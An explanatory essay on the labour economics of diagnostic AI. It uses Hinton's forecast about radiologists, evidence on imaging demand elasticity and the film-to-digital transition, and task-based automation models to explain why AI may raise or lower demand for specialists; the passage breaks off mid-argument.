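# Why better diagnostic AI can raise demand for the human specialists it was expected to replace

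## What was AI expected to do to radiologists, pathologists and translators?

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. The remark by Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks (programs that learn from examples), became a standard reference in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) and work. Ten years on, American hospitals are short of radiologists, while translators, whose work AI also learned to do, have lost jobs and pay. A tool that does part of a specialist's work can raise or lower demand for the specialist, depending largely on how much more of the service people want once it gets cheaper or quicker, and on whether people can use the tool without the specialist.

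### Hinton's forecast and its revisions

Short retellings of Hinton's prediction usually give only the five-year limit, but *Is the Singularity near*, an essay by a mostly retired radiologist, quotes him more fully. Hinton compared the radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. He called it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would do better than radiologists because it would get far more experience. He then added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The ten years ended in 2026.

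The economist Joshua Gans was there and recalls that nobody objected, although Hinton shared the stage with two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio. Gans found the argument compelling at the time. Looking back, he thinks Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would come to do the diagnostic task, but that his resulting advice to stop training radiologists depended on many things outside that expertise.

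Others made similar forecasts, including for pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue. Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016 that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists and pathologists. According to Health Imaging's *3 ways machine learning will disrupt radiology*, they reasoned that these doctors mostly interpret digitized images, which can be fed straight to an algorithm. AAMC's *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors* describes a Johns Hopkins radiologist who consoled a young colleague, whose wife was a pathologist, with the thought that at least he was not one himself. Saurabh Jha and Eric Topol made a milder proposal, summarized in *Radiologists and pathologists as information specialists*, to merge the two specialties into one profession that would interpret the important data and advise other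 doctors.

Forecasts that AI would replace radiologists may have discouraged medical students from entering the field. In *Premature Autopsy*, the physician Robert Wachter reports that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41 percent of radiology training places in 2020, and that the number choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled by 2024. He blames the forecasts for the dip but gives no figure from before 2016 to compare it with.

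Hinton repeated the forecast almost word for word to Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*. Stempniak, in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, reports that by May 2025 Hinton was telling the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. A month later he added an economic argument, which Burleigh (2025) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' says this sector will be safe*: health care, unlike most jobs, is "much more elastic", so if doctors became five times as efficient, everyone could have five times as much care for the same price.

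Hinton gave his fullest account in an interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He conceded that faster reading leads to more scans and that he had misunderstood the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did not particularly like people and, as Hinton saw it, only interpreted scans.

Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists stepping in on a few tricky cases. When the interviewer asked whether there would be more radiologists or fewer, he said he did not know. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings*, he says his timing was off by a factor of about three, which would extend the original five years to roughly 2031. He arrived at elasticity as an explanation after the fact, and the survival of the job does not prove it, because several other things could have had the same effect.

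### Why radiology looked like the clearest test

AI seemed more likely to replace radiologists early than any other highly trained workers. Nearly every X-ray, CT scan and MRI in the United States is already digital, according to the radiologist Po-Hao Chen in GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a CNN article that a University of Pennsylvania robotics laboratory republished. Hospitals hold enormous numbers of these images, often with a doctor's report attached, and learning programs need such labelled examples. Much of the work also looks like pattern recognition, which deep learning had just become good at.

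Researchers could also compare programs with doctors on benchmarks, which are standardized tests with known answers. CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia and could classify a new image in under a second. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, an article by the researcher Deena Mousa in Works in Progress, gives that example and concludes that if the most extreme predictions about AI and jobs were true, the evidence should have appeared first in radiology.

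This picture left out context. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert, told Wachter that the forecasters understood computer vision but not radiology. Wachter remembers a chest radiologist from the early years of AIDS who would call the same faint smudge on an X-ray normal in one patient and a deadly pneumonia in another, depending on who the patient was.

### What the three specialists do and who pays them

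A radiologist is a physician who chooses how to scan a patient, interprets the images and writes a report for the doctor who ordered them. Some radiologists also carry out procedures, using live images to guide their instruments. Radiologic technologists operate the scanners. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) describes a shortage of 600 workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, but these are technologists, not radiologists. Estimates of how much time radiologists spend reading images vary. A study of three hospitals, cited by Works in Progress, found that they spent 36 percent of their time directly interpreting images. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averaged two observational studies and got 66.7 percent for performing and interpreting imaging exams, and 0.2 percent for talking to patients. The 66.7 percent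 includes hands-on procedures, which explains some of the gap. American radiologists get most of their income from private insurers and from Medicare and Medicaid, the public programmes for older and poorer people, rather than from patients or the doctors who order the scans.

A pathologist is a physician who diagnoses disease from tissue and cells. After a biopsy, laboratory staff cut the sample into thin slices, stain them and mount them on glass. The pathologist examines the slides under a microscope, or on a screen if the laboratory has scanned them, and decides, for instance, whether a lump is cancer and, if so, what kind. Surgeons and cancer doctors then act on the report, and most patients never meet their pathologist. The same insurers, public programmes and hospitals that pay for radiology also pay for pathology.

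Translators turn written text, such as contracts, instruction manuals, subtitles or novels, from one language into another; interpreters do the same with speech. Many translators work freelance for agencies, companies, publishers and public bodies, which often pay by the word. Except for official documents and court work, buyers can usually choose to accept a machine translation. Some now hire translators only for post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) gives live translation software at public events as an example of technology that easily takes a human's place.

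### Tasks, jobs and demand

Economists who study automation start with the task, a single piece of work such as reading a scan. A job is the whole set of tasks an employer or client pays a person to do. Carrying plates is one of a waiter's tasks, and a restaurant that buys a robot to do it still needs someone to take orders and handle complaints.

Labour demand is the number of hours of a specialist's work that buyers want at each level of pay, which is different from the number of people employed. If a town has one piano teacher and twenty more children decide to learn, demand rises, but the town still has one teacher, who now has a waiting list and can probably charge more. The supply of radiologists is also slow to grow, because each one needs years of hospital training and places are limited. American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, according to Works in Progress.

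A tool is a substitute for a worker if improving the tool lowers demand for the worker, and a complement if improving it raises that demand. Better ticket machines mean fewer clerks at the station window. Better and cheaper aeroplanes mean more pilots. Steele and Cruz use a standard formula to show where the difference comes from. Output Y depends on technology A and human hours H:

Y = [αA^ρ + (1 − α)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

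The weight α is the importance of the technology, and ρ sets how easily technology and people can replace each other. With 10 units of each and equal weights, output is 10 reports. Doubling the power of the technology raises output to 13.3 reports if the two are hard to swap (ρ = −1), and to 14.8 if they are easy to swap (ρ = 0.8), because the shortage of human hours then limits output less. After this upgrade, one more human hour adds 78 percent more output than it did before if the two are hard to swap, but only 8 percent more if they are easy to swap. An employer in the hard-to-swap case therefore has a strong reason to want more human time, provided that someone will buy the extra reports.

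Whether that proviso holds depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the amount bought when the price falls by one percent. If a cinema cuts its prices by 10 percent and sells 20 percent more tickets, the elasticity is about 2. A shop that cuts the price of table salt by 10 percent will sell hardly any more salt. In the Big Technology interview, Hinton gives call centres as his example of inelastic demand, and he expects AI to replace everyone who works in them. His interviewer was less sure, because he had heard that companies whose AI handles password resets now let their staff spend longer with each caller. An occupation's elasticity is hard to know without measuring it.

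A specialist must review and sign the output of assistive AI, while autonomous AI may issue a result that no specialist has read. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, sets a much higher bar for autonomous tools. Works in Progress explains that without a doctor checking the results, a hidden fault could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed.

### The Jevons effect

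The idea that efficiency can increase the use of a resource goes back to *The Coal Question*, an 1865 book by the English economist William Stanley Jevons on how long Britain's mines could last. Jevons wrote that, as a rule, "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption". He was disputing a hopeful view of the time, quoted in Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency*, that better engines would get far more work out of coal while the amount burned stayed level or fell. A steam engine that burns less coal for the same work makes power cheaper. Owners then install engines where steam had never been profitable, and the country may end up burning more coal although each engine burns less.

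When the argument is applied to labour, specialist hours take the place of coal. If software halves the time a radiologist needs for each scan, total hours rise only if doctors order more than twice as many scans. In Hinton's own example, doctors become five times as efficient and deliver five times as much care, so their total hours stay the same rather than rise.

The analogy with coal can also mislead, because a better steam engine still needs coal, whereas a good enough scan-reading program might not need a radiologist. Steele and Cruz therefore argue that the Jevons effect applies to an occupation only if demand for the work responds strongly to price and technology is a poor replacement for the person.

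### The puzzle and its rival explanations

By February 2026 the FDA had approved 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices, and 1,041 of them were for radiology, according to GRASP Lab. Yet the number of active American radiologists had grown by about 10 percent in ten years, and their average pay had reached $571,000, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports. At least four explanations are on offer:

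- Demand grew because the work got cheaper. Software cut the cost of a scan or the wait for a result, so doctors ordered more of them. This is the Jevons effect, and if it is right, scanning should have grown most where the software saved the most time.
- The human part of the job became more valuable. Once software speeds up the routine reading, what remains (the hard cases, the advice to other doctors, the procedures) limits how many patients a hospital can treat. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that doctors who automate one or two tasks simply expand the time they give to the others.
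- Hospitals hardly used the AI. Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used any AI at all in their practice, and a 2025 survey in which only 19 percent of those trying it out reported a high degree of success. Demand would then have risen anyway, as Americans got older and more of them had health insurance.
- Law and scarce training places protected the job. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, and a shortage of new radiologists pushes up the pay of existing ones.

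More than one of these explanations can be true, and none covers everything. Scarce training places can explain high pay, for example, but not why doctors order more scans. The explanations also lead to different expectations. If the law is what protects radiologists, their position could change within a few years of a new payment rule, however elastic the demand for their work. If hospitals hardly used the software, the decade barely tested the predictions about AI. Gans likens radiologists to the canary in a coal mine and takes some comfort from finding the bird alive, but their survival is reassuring only if they have been exposed to AI's effects.

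Translation is a useful comparison because it had much less protection than radiology or pathology. Most buyers don't need a licensed translator's signature, no hospital training scheme limits entry to the trade, and anyone with a phone can use the software.

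## How much must demand grow before faster work needs more specialists?

In Hinton's example, doctors become five times as efficient. Demand for them would then rise if people wanted six times as much care and fall if they wanted only four times as much. More generally, a tool that saves specialists' time raises demand for them only if demand for their work grows by a larger factor than their efficiency does. Hospital records give some idea of whether this has happened.

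### The volume condition

The specialist hours a radiology department needs are the hours per scan multiplied by the number of scans. Suppose AI saves a share s of the hours. Each scan then takes (1 − s) of the old time, and the total returns to its old level only when the department handles 1/(1 − s) times as many scans. For total hours to rise, volume must grow by more than

s / (1 − s)

If AI cuts the time a specialist spends on each scan by 10 percent, the number of scans must grow by more than 11 percent before more specialists are needed. A few years of ordinary growth might be enough. With a 50 percent saving, the number of scans must more than double, and with an 80 percent saving it must grow to more than five times its original level. The required growth rises much faster than the saving, so demand in a specialty may grow enough to offset a modest tool but not a very good one. Each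 threshold equals the rise in scans per hour, so volume must grow faster than productivity.

The amount by which demand must grow is the same whatever causes the growth. In the United States, an ageing population and rising cancer rates are pushing up demand for scans, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026). If causes like these added 3 percent a year, they would offset an 18 percent time saving in just under seven years, even without lower prices or shorter waits. Radiologists would be as busy as before, but this would not be a Jevons effect, which requires the saving itself to cause the extra scans.

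### How much of the job is reading

The size of s depends on how much of a radiologist's time goes to the task that AI speeds up. The figure of 36 percent comes from *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013), in which a trained observer followed 14 staff radiologists through their working days and logged what they did. The study covered one academic hospital and two community hospitals in October and November 2012, as Diagnostic Imaging reports. The radiologists spent 36.4 percent of their clinical time interpreting images and 43.8 percent on non-interpretative tasks, according to Health Imaging.

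If AI halves reading time, it saves about 18 of every 100 hours. The same workload then takes 82 hours, so volume must rise by about 22 percent (100 / 82 ≈ 1.22) to fill the 100 hours again.

The 22 percent figure is the low end because it assumes that the rest of the job grows in step with the number of scans. Calls to other doctors about results probably do, but teaching probably doesn't. If only the reading and the 43.8 percent grew with volume, scans would have to rise by 29 percent. If only the reading did, scans would have to double.

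The 36 percent figure is for radiologists who work on site in hospitals. One reader of the Works in Progress article objected that many radiologists now work fully remotely, with almost no contact with patients and little with other doctors. Another pointed out that the study counted meals and personal time as part of the working day, and that much of the remaining time went on teaching and hands-on procedures, which not all radiologists do. If a remote radiologist spends, say, 90 percent of the day on images, the same software would save 45 percent of the hours, and volume would have to rise by 82 percent to keep total hours the same. Remote radiologists are therefore much more exposed to a loss of work than the hospital figure implies.

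### The elasticity condition

How many extra scans a saving brings in depends first on how far it lowers the price. Call the specialist's cost share c: the part of a scan's price that pays for the specialist's time. If AI saves a share s of that time and the hospital passes the whole saving on, the price falls by c × s. With an elasticity of demand e, buyers then order about e × c × s more scans, while each scan needs s less specialist time. For small savings, total hours change by roughly

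e·c·s − s = s(e·c − 1)

which is positive only if e times c exceeds 1.

The cost share matters because the price of a scan also covers the machine, the building, the technologist and the paperwork. American insurers often split the payment into a professional component for the radiologist and a technical component for the rest, in proportions that vary from scan to scan. If we assume the radiologist's share is 20 percent, elasticity must exceed 5. In the hospital example, an 18 percent saving of time lowers the price by only 3.6 percent, and that discount has to bring in 22 percent more scans to keep the radiologists' total hours from falling.

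For larger savings, the approximation understates the threshold. If elasticity stays constant, the exact threshold is ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − c·s), which is 5.4 for the 18 percent saving, 6.6 for a 50 percent saving and 9.2 for an 80 percent saving. The threshold rises because the price can fall by at most the specialist's 20 percent share, however little time the specialist spends on each scan.

If the radiologist's time made up a larger share of the price, demand would not need to be as elastic. At 50 percent, the elasticity would have to exceed about 2. Even at 100 percent, it would have to exceed 1, and the best available estimates for insured patients are far below that.

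### What insured patients do when a scan gets cheaper

*Health care demand elasticities by type of service* (Ellis, Martins and Zhu, 2017) gives the most detailed estimates, using insurance claims from 73 large American employers that cover 171 million person-months. Many American plans have a deductible, the amount patients must pay each year before the insurer starts to contribute, so the same scan can cost a patient more in January than in November. The study relates each person's monthly spending to these changes in price. Sick people reach their deductible sooner, which would confuse cause and effect, so the researchers predicted each patient's share of the bill from the average share that colleagues in the same plan paid that month.

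They also had to guess which price patients have in mind. Their preferred version assumes that patients go by what they paid last time, while the alternative assumes that patients already know what their next visit will cost.

| Type of scan | Elasticity, last price paid | Elasticity, next price known |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 0.29 | 2.21 |
| CT | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| X-ray | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Ultrasound | 0.14 | 0.56 |
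| Mammogram | 0.11 | 1.97 |

The estimates in the second column are much less stable. The same method gives an elasticity of 2.35 for hospital inpatient care, which Ellis and colleagues call implausible. But even the column's MRI elasticity of 2.21 would not be enough with a cost share of 20 percent. A 3.6 percent price cut increases MRI scans by about 1 percent on the preferred estimate and about 8 percent on the alternative, while the required increase is 22 percent. The estimates cover people under 65 and capture only responses within a year, so the long-run response could be larger, but it would have to be many times the preferred estimate to reach 22 percent.

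Two cruder comparisons support the same conclusion. HealthDay (2016) reports on a study of more than 21 million people, in which adults in high-deductible plans had 7.5 percent fewer imaging tests than those in other plans. That reduction is small compared with the difference in what the patients had to pay, although the researchers considered it large. Some of it may reflect healthier people choosing high-deductible plans.

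The second comparison comes from *Decomposition of medical imaging spending growth between 2010 and 2021* (Horný, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which covers Americans insured through an employer. MRI prices rose by 2 percent while consumer prices rose by 24 percent, a fall of nearly a fifth in real terms. Yet the study's figures imply only about 3 percent more MRI scans per insured person. Other changes in those years, including campaigns against unnecessary scans, mean this isn't a clean estimate of elasticity. But the response was far weaker than a 22 percent rise in demand after a 3.6 percent discount.

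A lower price also may not lead to more scans. The doctor who orders a scan doesn't pay for it, and the insurer that pays would often prefer fewer. A clinic that owns a scanner earns what the insurer pays, so a price cut gives it less reason to do each extra scan.

### Why waiting time can do more than money

Economists use the term "full price" for the combined money, waiting and trouble that a scan requires of patients and doctors. Insurance hides much of the money part, but a doctor who has to decide on treatment still notices a three-day wait for the report.

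*Radiology reporting* recounts that when radiologists worked from film, reports often took days, and a doctor who needed an urgent answer usually had to walk to the radiology department and find the right radiologist. At a Norwegian hospital that went digital in 2005, images became available on every ward within five minutes, according to *Does improved access to diagnostic imaging results reduce hospital length of stay?*. In a survey reported in *Impact of filmless imaging on the frequency of clinician review* (Reiner, Siegel and colleagues, 1998), doctors at a veterans' hospital in Baltimore estimated that digital images saved them 44 minutes on average.

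A modest gain in reading speed can also shorten waits by a much larger proportion. Suppose a department receives 95 scans a day and can read 100. In the simplest queueing model, with scans arriving at random, the average time from arrival to report is one day divided by the spare capacity of five scans, or nearly five hours. Cutting the hours per scan by 18 percent raises capacity to 122 scans a day and reduces the average to under an hour. If waiting made up half of the full price, the full price would fall by about 40 percent, and an elasticity of only 0.4 would produce the required 22 percent increase in scans. The same saving needed an elasticity of 5.4 when it acted through money alone.

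Once doctors order 22 percent more scans, however, the department receives 116 a day and the average wait returns to about four hours. The extra demand lasts only if the hospital hires more readers to keep the wait short, or if doctors are used to ordering more by then and keep doing so despite the wait.

Faster reading also shortens only the part of the wait that reading causes. *Computed Tomography Turnaround Times in the Emergency Department*, by Vernace, Bancroft and colleagues, describes a hospital that cut CT turnaround by 52 percent over five years, and the radiologists' part of it by 80 percent. Emergency patients didn't go home correspondingly sooner, because they were also waiting for other things.

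### The move from film to digital images

Radiology became much faster before AI, when hospitals replaced film with picture archiving and communication systems (PACS) in the 1990s and 2000s. These systems store scans digitally and show them on any connected screen. Works in Progress treats this change as a precedent for AI. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year of the switch. The median time to a report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients discharged from emergency departments, and from 84 to 35 for admitted patients. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

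Imaging as a whole grew by 60 percent, which is more than the 27 percent that plain X-rays needed to meet the volume condition but less than the 98 percent that CT needed. But CT grew much faster than the overall figure. According to Health Imaging's *Imaging growth halted after 2005*, CT use among Medicare patients grew by 14.3 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, which compounds to 95 percent in five years. So CT had nearly reached the 98 percent threshold by 2005, and it was still growing.

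The 98 percent figure probably overstates how much time the screens saved. Such studies usually measure productivity as scans per radiologist, which also rises when a faster scanner sends more work to the same staff. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study finds radiologists work faster when interpreting soft-copy CT* describes a study that timed radiologists directly and found that reading a CT took 16.2 percent less time on screen than on film. With that time saving, CT volume had to grow by only 19 percent before more radiologists were needed.

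Gains also varied between hospitals. Health Imaging's *PACS deployment powers productivity improvement* reports that PACS raised productivity significantly at Massachusetts General Hospital but had no visible effect at New York University's medical centre. Yee reports in *PACS drives 70% growth in radiologist productivity, study finds* that the average American radiologist became 70 percent more productive over 15 years, and that the researchers attributed much of the gain to PACS.

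St George's Hospital in London installed PACS and digital dictation in June 2003. The average wait for a plain X-ray report then fell from 6.8 days to five, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study quantifies report turnaround and productivity improvements under PACS*. Reports per full-time radiologist rose by 18 percent, according to Health Imaging's *PACS powers productivity improvements*, so the hospital needed 18 percent more scans to keep the same number of radiologists busy.

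The Baltimore veterans' hospital makes it easier to judge whether digital images themselves bring in that many scans, because similar hospitals were still using film. Between 1993 and 1996 its scans per inpatient day rose by 82 percent, compared with 38 percent at a similar veterans' hospital in Philadelphia that still used film and 11 percent across all veterans' hospitals. Scans per outpatient visit rose by 21 percent in Baltimore and 1 percent in Philadelphia, and fell by 19 percent nationally. After allowing for Philadelphia's growth, Baltimore's rate rose by about 32 percent for inpatients and 20 percent for outpatients. The inpatient figure is well above the 19 percent threshold implied by the timing study, and the outpatient figure is just above it. These are rates, so if patients were also spending fewer days in hospital, total scans grew by less. Still, this is the best evidence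 that quicker, easier access to images can itself create enough demand to use up the time it saves. The hospital's doctors were salaried, so they had no fee to gain from ordering a scan.

The results were different in English hospitals. *Implementation of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)* (Collin, Reeves and colleagues, 2008) compared one hospital trust that introduced PACS in 2001–2 with three that did not, using patient records from 2000 to 2005. There was no general rise in plain X-rays. The share of inpatients who had a CT scan rose from 8.1 to 10.2 percent in the trust with PACS, but it rose by more in the others. CT scans at outpatient appointments increased tenfold from a very low level in the trust with PACS, and nearly as much in one of the trusts without it.

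Collin and colleagues also found fewer repeat X-rays at consecutive outpatient appointments under PACS, plausibly because doctors could find the earlier image. A digital system can therefore also reduce demand, because some film-era scans replaced mislaid ones.

### Scanners, fees and lawsuits

If halving the wait for a report caused the entire 60 percent rise in American imaging, the elasticity of demand with respect to waiting time would be about 0.7 (ln 1.6 divided by ln 2). This is an upper limit because other factors also increased imaging.

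Scanners became faster and showed more, and doctors found new uses for them. Whole-body CT was reserved for exceptional trauma patients until the early 2000s but is now a common choice, according to Works in Progress. AuntMinnie's *CDC report* reports that the use of advanced scans in emergency departments rose fivefold among adults under 65 and fourfold among older adults in the years up to 2007. Faster scanners and faster reports both make such scans practical when time is short, and the totals don't separate their effects. Arenson, who led a study of academic departments' workloads, credited PACS with raising productivity by 25 to 30 percent but attributed the surge in CT and MRI partly to better technique and partly to an ageing population, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

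Fee-for-service payment, which pays doctors for each scan, gave some of them a reason to order more. At one large California insurer, MRI use rose by 51 percent between 2000 and 2004. AuntMinnie's *Self-referral boosts imaging use for private payors* links the growth to self-referral, in which doctors send patients to scanners they profit from. By 2006, Medicare spending per patient on scans in doctors' offices ranged from $62 in Vermont to $472 in Florida. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, took the gap as a sign that some scans were unnecessary.

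Fees can't fully explain the growth in imaging, because it also rose sharply in a managed care plan, according to UCSF's *Study finds rise in rate of diagnostic imaging in managed care* (2008). Such a plan collects fixed premiums, so it has good reason to limit tests. Diagnostic Imaging reports that CT and MRI use there grew at nearly the same rate for the abdomen, spine, chest and nervous system, and that the researchers suspected some of the increase had little to do with patients' symptoms. New kinds of scan were mostly added to old ones instead of replacing them.

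The effect of defensive medicine, the ordering of tests to guard against lawsuits, is harder to measure. *A hurdle and negative binomial model approach to analyzing the gender differences* cites estimates that 20 to 50 percent of imaging may be unnecessary and mentions defensive medicine as one setting where this occurs. Those estimates cover all imaging, so they don't show how much of the growth was unnecessary. Doctors also feared lawsuits when scans were on film, so this fear explains growth only if it increased or if faster scans made it easier to act on.

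No study divides the 60 percent among these causes, but the Baltimore comparison allows a rough estimate for one hospital. Nearly half of Baltimore's inpatient growth would have happened without PACS, judging by Philadelphia, or about an eighth, judging by the national figure.

Imaging later stopped growing even though hospitals kept their digital systems, which suggests that payment rules mattered a great deal. Yee reports in *New study confirms stabilization of imaging use* that scans per 1,000 Medicare patients rose from 3,873 in 2003 to a peak of 4,422 in 2008, then fell to 3,410 in 2016. Privately insured patients followed a similar but milder course. Part of the fall is a change in counting, because Medicare began to combine some pairs of scans under a single billing code. But the slowdown had begun by 2006, and Health Imaging lists among its causes payment cuts, higher charges to patients,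 fear of radiation and insurers' requirements for prior approval. Shorter waits may have raised demand once, but they didn't keep it growing.

The number of scans can grow faster than radiologists' work because other doctors also provide imaging. When a cardiologist buys a scanner and reads the images, the national total rises but radiologists get no extra work. *Nonradiologist Imaging Surges 63 Percent* (Imaging Technology News, 2009) reports that imaging in private offices rose by 63 percent in ten years of Medicare data, and that doctors other than radiologists accounted for a large part of the growth. Diagnostic Imaging reports that radiologists provided a smaller share of scans in regions where Medicare patients had more of them, and only 58 percent in the Atlanta region, where use was highest. The American volume figures therefore make the film-to-digital case look somewhat stronger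 than it was.

### Budgets, invitations and saturation

A hospital with a fixed imaging budget spends the same amount whatever a scan costs. If the cost falls by 3.6 percent, it can afford 3.7 percent more scans, an elasticity of 1. Since the specialist's cost share is always below 1, e times c is also below 1, and a fixed budget can never meet the elasticity condition. The hospital might keep all its radiologists and use the time saved to shorten its queue, but it would not need more of them. In the public hospitals of South Africa's Western Cape, scans per 1,000 people rose by only 5 percent between 2009 and 2019, according to *Trends in public sector radiological usage in the Western Cape Province*.

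Screening by invitation limits demand even more. A national breast screening programme invites women of certain ages every two or three years, and faster reading doesn't add anyone to the list. The elasticity is therefore close to zero, and nearly every hour that AI saves is an hour the programme no longer needs to buy. Trials in these programmes can measure saved time well but provide little evidence about demand. A government could widen the age range or invite women more often, but that would be a policy decision, and the government would probably consider the harm from false alarms as well as the cost of reading.

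Elsewhere, demand approaches saturation. *Utilization of CT and MRI scanning in Taiwan, 2000–2017* reports that CT use under Taiwan's national health insurance grew 9 to 12 percent a year between 2001 and 2004 but only 3 percent in 2017, while MRI growth fell from a peak of 24 percent to 2 percent. The first scanners in a region serve patients whose treatment depends on the result, and later ones increasingly serve patients whose doctors could have managed without a scan. An elasticity measured while CT was still spreading may therefore be too high for a country that already scans almost everyone who might benefit.

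## Why can automating part of a job make the rest more valuable?

In the hospital example, AI freed 18 of every 100 hours, and scans had to grow by 22 percent to fill them if radiologists did nothing else with the time. But radiologists could also spend it on the patients they already have, by looking longer at a hard case or calling the surgeon. The hospital would then need as many radiologists as before without any extra scans. It might even want more if an hour of this other work became more valuable once software did the reading.

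### Prediction needs a decision

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat recent AI as a technology for prediction, which means using existing data to fill in missing information. For example, a program might predict the chance that a shadow on a lung is cancer. The prediction has value only if it affects a decision, and a decision also needs judgement, the economists' term for weighing how much each possible outcome matters.

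Suppose software estimates a 5 percent chance of cancer, and a doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy. If missing a cancer is k times as bad as doing a needless biopsy, the biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of cancer exceeds 1/(1 + k). With k at 50, the threshold is about 2 percent, so the patient should have the biopsy. For a frail patient, who might suffer more from the procedure, k could be 10. The threshold is then about 9 percent, so the doctor should wait. Better software makes the 5 percent estimate more reliable, but someone still has to judge how much worse a missed cancer would be than a needless biopsy for each patient.

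Cheaper predictions can therefore raise the value of people with good judgement. They can also remove the need for a person, if someone can specify in advance how to respond to every prediction. Agrawal and his co-authors give the example of Rio Tinto, a mining company that put dozens of self-driving trucks to work at remote Australian mines in 2016. Once software could predict hazards on these controlled roads, the steering could be automated too. Brain surgery is an example of predictions making a person's judgement more valuable. A pen-like camera predicts with more than 90 percent accuracy whether a piece of tissue is cancerous, and the surgeon uses the answer to remove more of the tumour and less of the healthy brain.

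Workers whose main skill is prediction are in a weaker position. London taxi drivers used to spend two to four years memorizing the city's streets, and route-finding apps now give any driver much the same knowledge.

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 29 tasks for radiologists, and Agrawal and colleagues judge that image recognition directly affects only two. That count understates the effect, because reading images alone took 36 percent of hospital radiologists' time. The economists conclude that the number of radiologists could rise or fall, depending partly on demand for scans and partly on whether radiologists keep the remaining tasks or other staff take them over.

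### When task qualities multiply

The economist David Autor argued in 2015 that when a machine makes some steps of a process cheaper or more reliable, it "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022). He drew on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, one bad step can ruin the whole product, however good the others are.

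Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to a worker who has a fixed amount of time and several tasks. The economist Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mathematics. A job has n tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities. The worker has h hours, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. With the hours spread evenly, output is (ah/n)^n. The employer can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ. If machines take over k tasks, the worker divides the same h hours among the n − k that remain, and output becomes

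θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a radiologist has only three tasks: choosing the scan, reading it and advising the surgeon. The quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. If the radiologist splits the day evenly, each task has a quality of 1/3, and output is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. If software does the reading at a quality of 1/2, the radiologist can spend half the day on each of the other two tasks. Output is then 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, more than three times as much.

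The software reads better than the radiologist did, at 0.5 instead of 0.33, which multiplies output by 1.5. The radiologist also has more time for the other two tasks, which multiplies output by another 2.25. Gans and Goldfarb call this second effect the focus mechanism. It is strong enough that the software could be worse than the radiologist and still help. Output stays at 1/27 if the software's quality is 4/27, or about 0.15, less than half the radiologist's 0.33, and any quality above that raises output.

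The bar is that low only if twice the time gives twice the quality. If quality grows only with the square root of time, the software must reach two thirds of the radiologist's quality to break even, instead of 44 percent. If extra time hardly improves the other tasks, the software must be about as good as the radiologist. The focus mechanism therefore matters most in jobs where people do important things in a hurry. A radiologist who has no time to call the surgeon about an ambiguous scan could do much more good with a free hour than one who already makes every useful call.

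The same limit applies to a more optimistic claim by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. According to Gans in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Amodei argued in May 2026 that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10 percent. Without more customers, they would have to spend ten times as long on that work for each customer, and the extra time would have to be worth its cost. Gans thinks lawyers might use the time saved on document review to understand their clients better, but he also thinks fewer lawyers might do a smaller job.

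Multiplication also affects which tools an employer buys. In the example, automating one task raises output by 0.088, and automating a second adds another 0.125. If each tool costs the equivalent of 0.1, buying one loses money but buying both makes a small profit. An employer may therefore ignore a steadily improving tool for years and then adopt several at once. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that the steps AI carries out tend to be next to each other, and that AI does less of a job if the steps it could do are scattered. That fits the prediction, although employers may also group automated steps to avoid passing work between people and software.

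### The last task

Once software does two of the three tasks at a quality of 0.5, the radiologist can spend the whole day advising the surgeon. That task now has a quality of 1, and output is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If software takes over the advice as well, again at 0.5, output falls back to 0.125, and the radiologist has no other task to improve with the time saved. The employer may still prefer this because it no longer pays a radiologist.

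How much the radiologist is worth at this stage depends on how good the software is:
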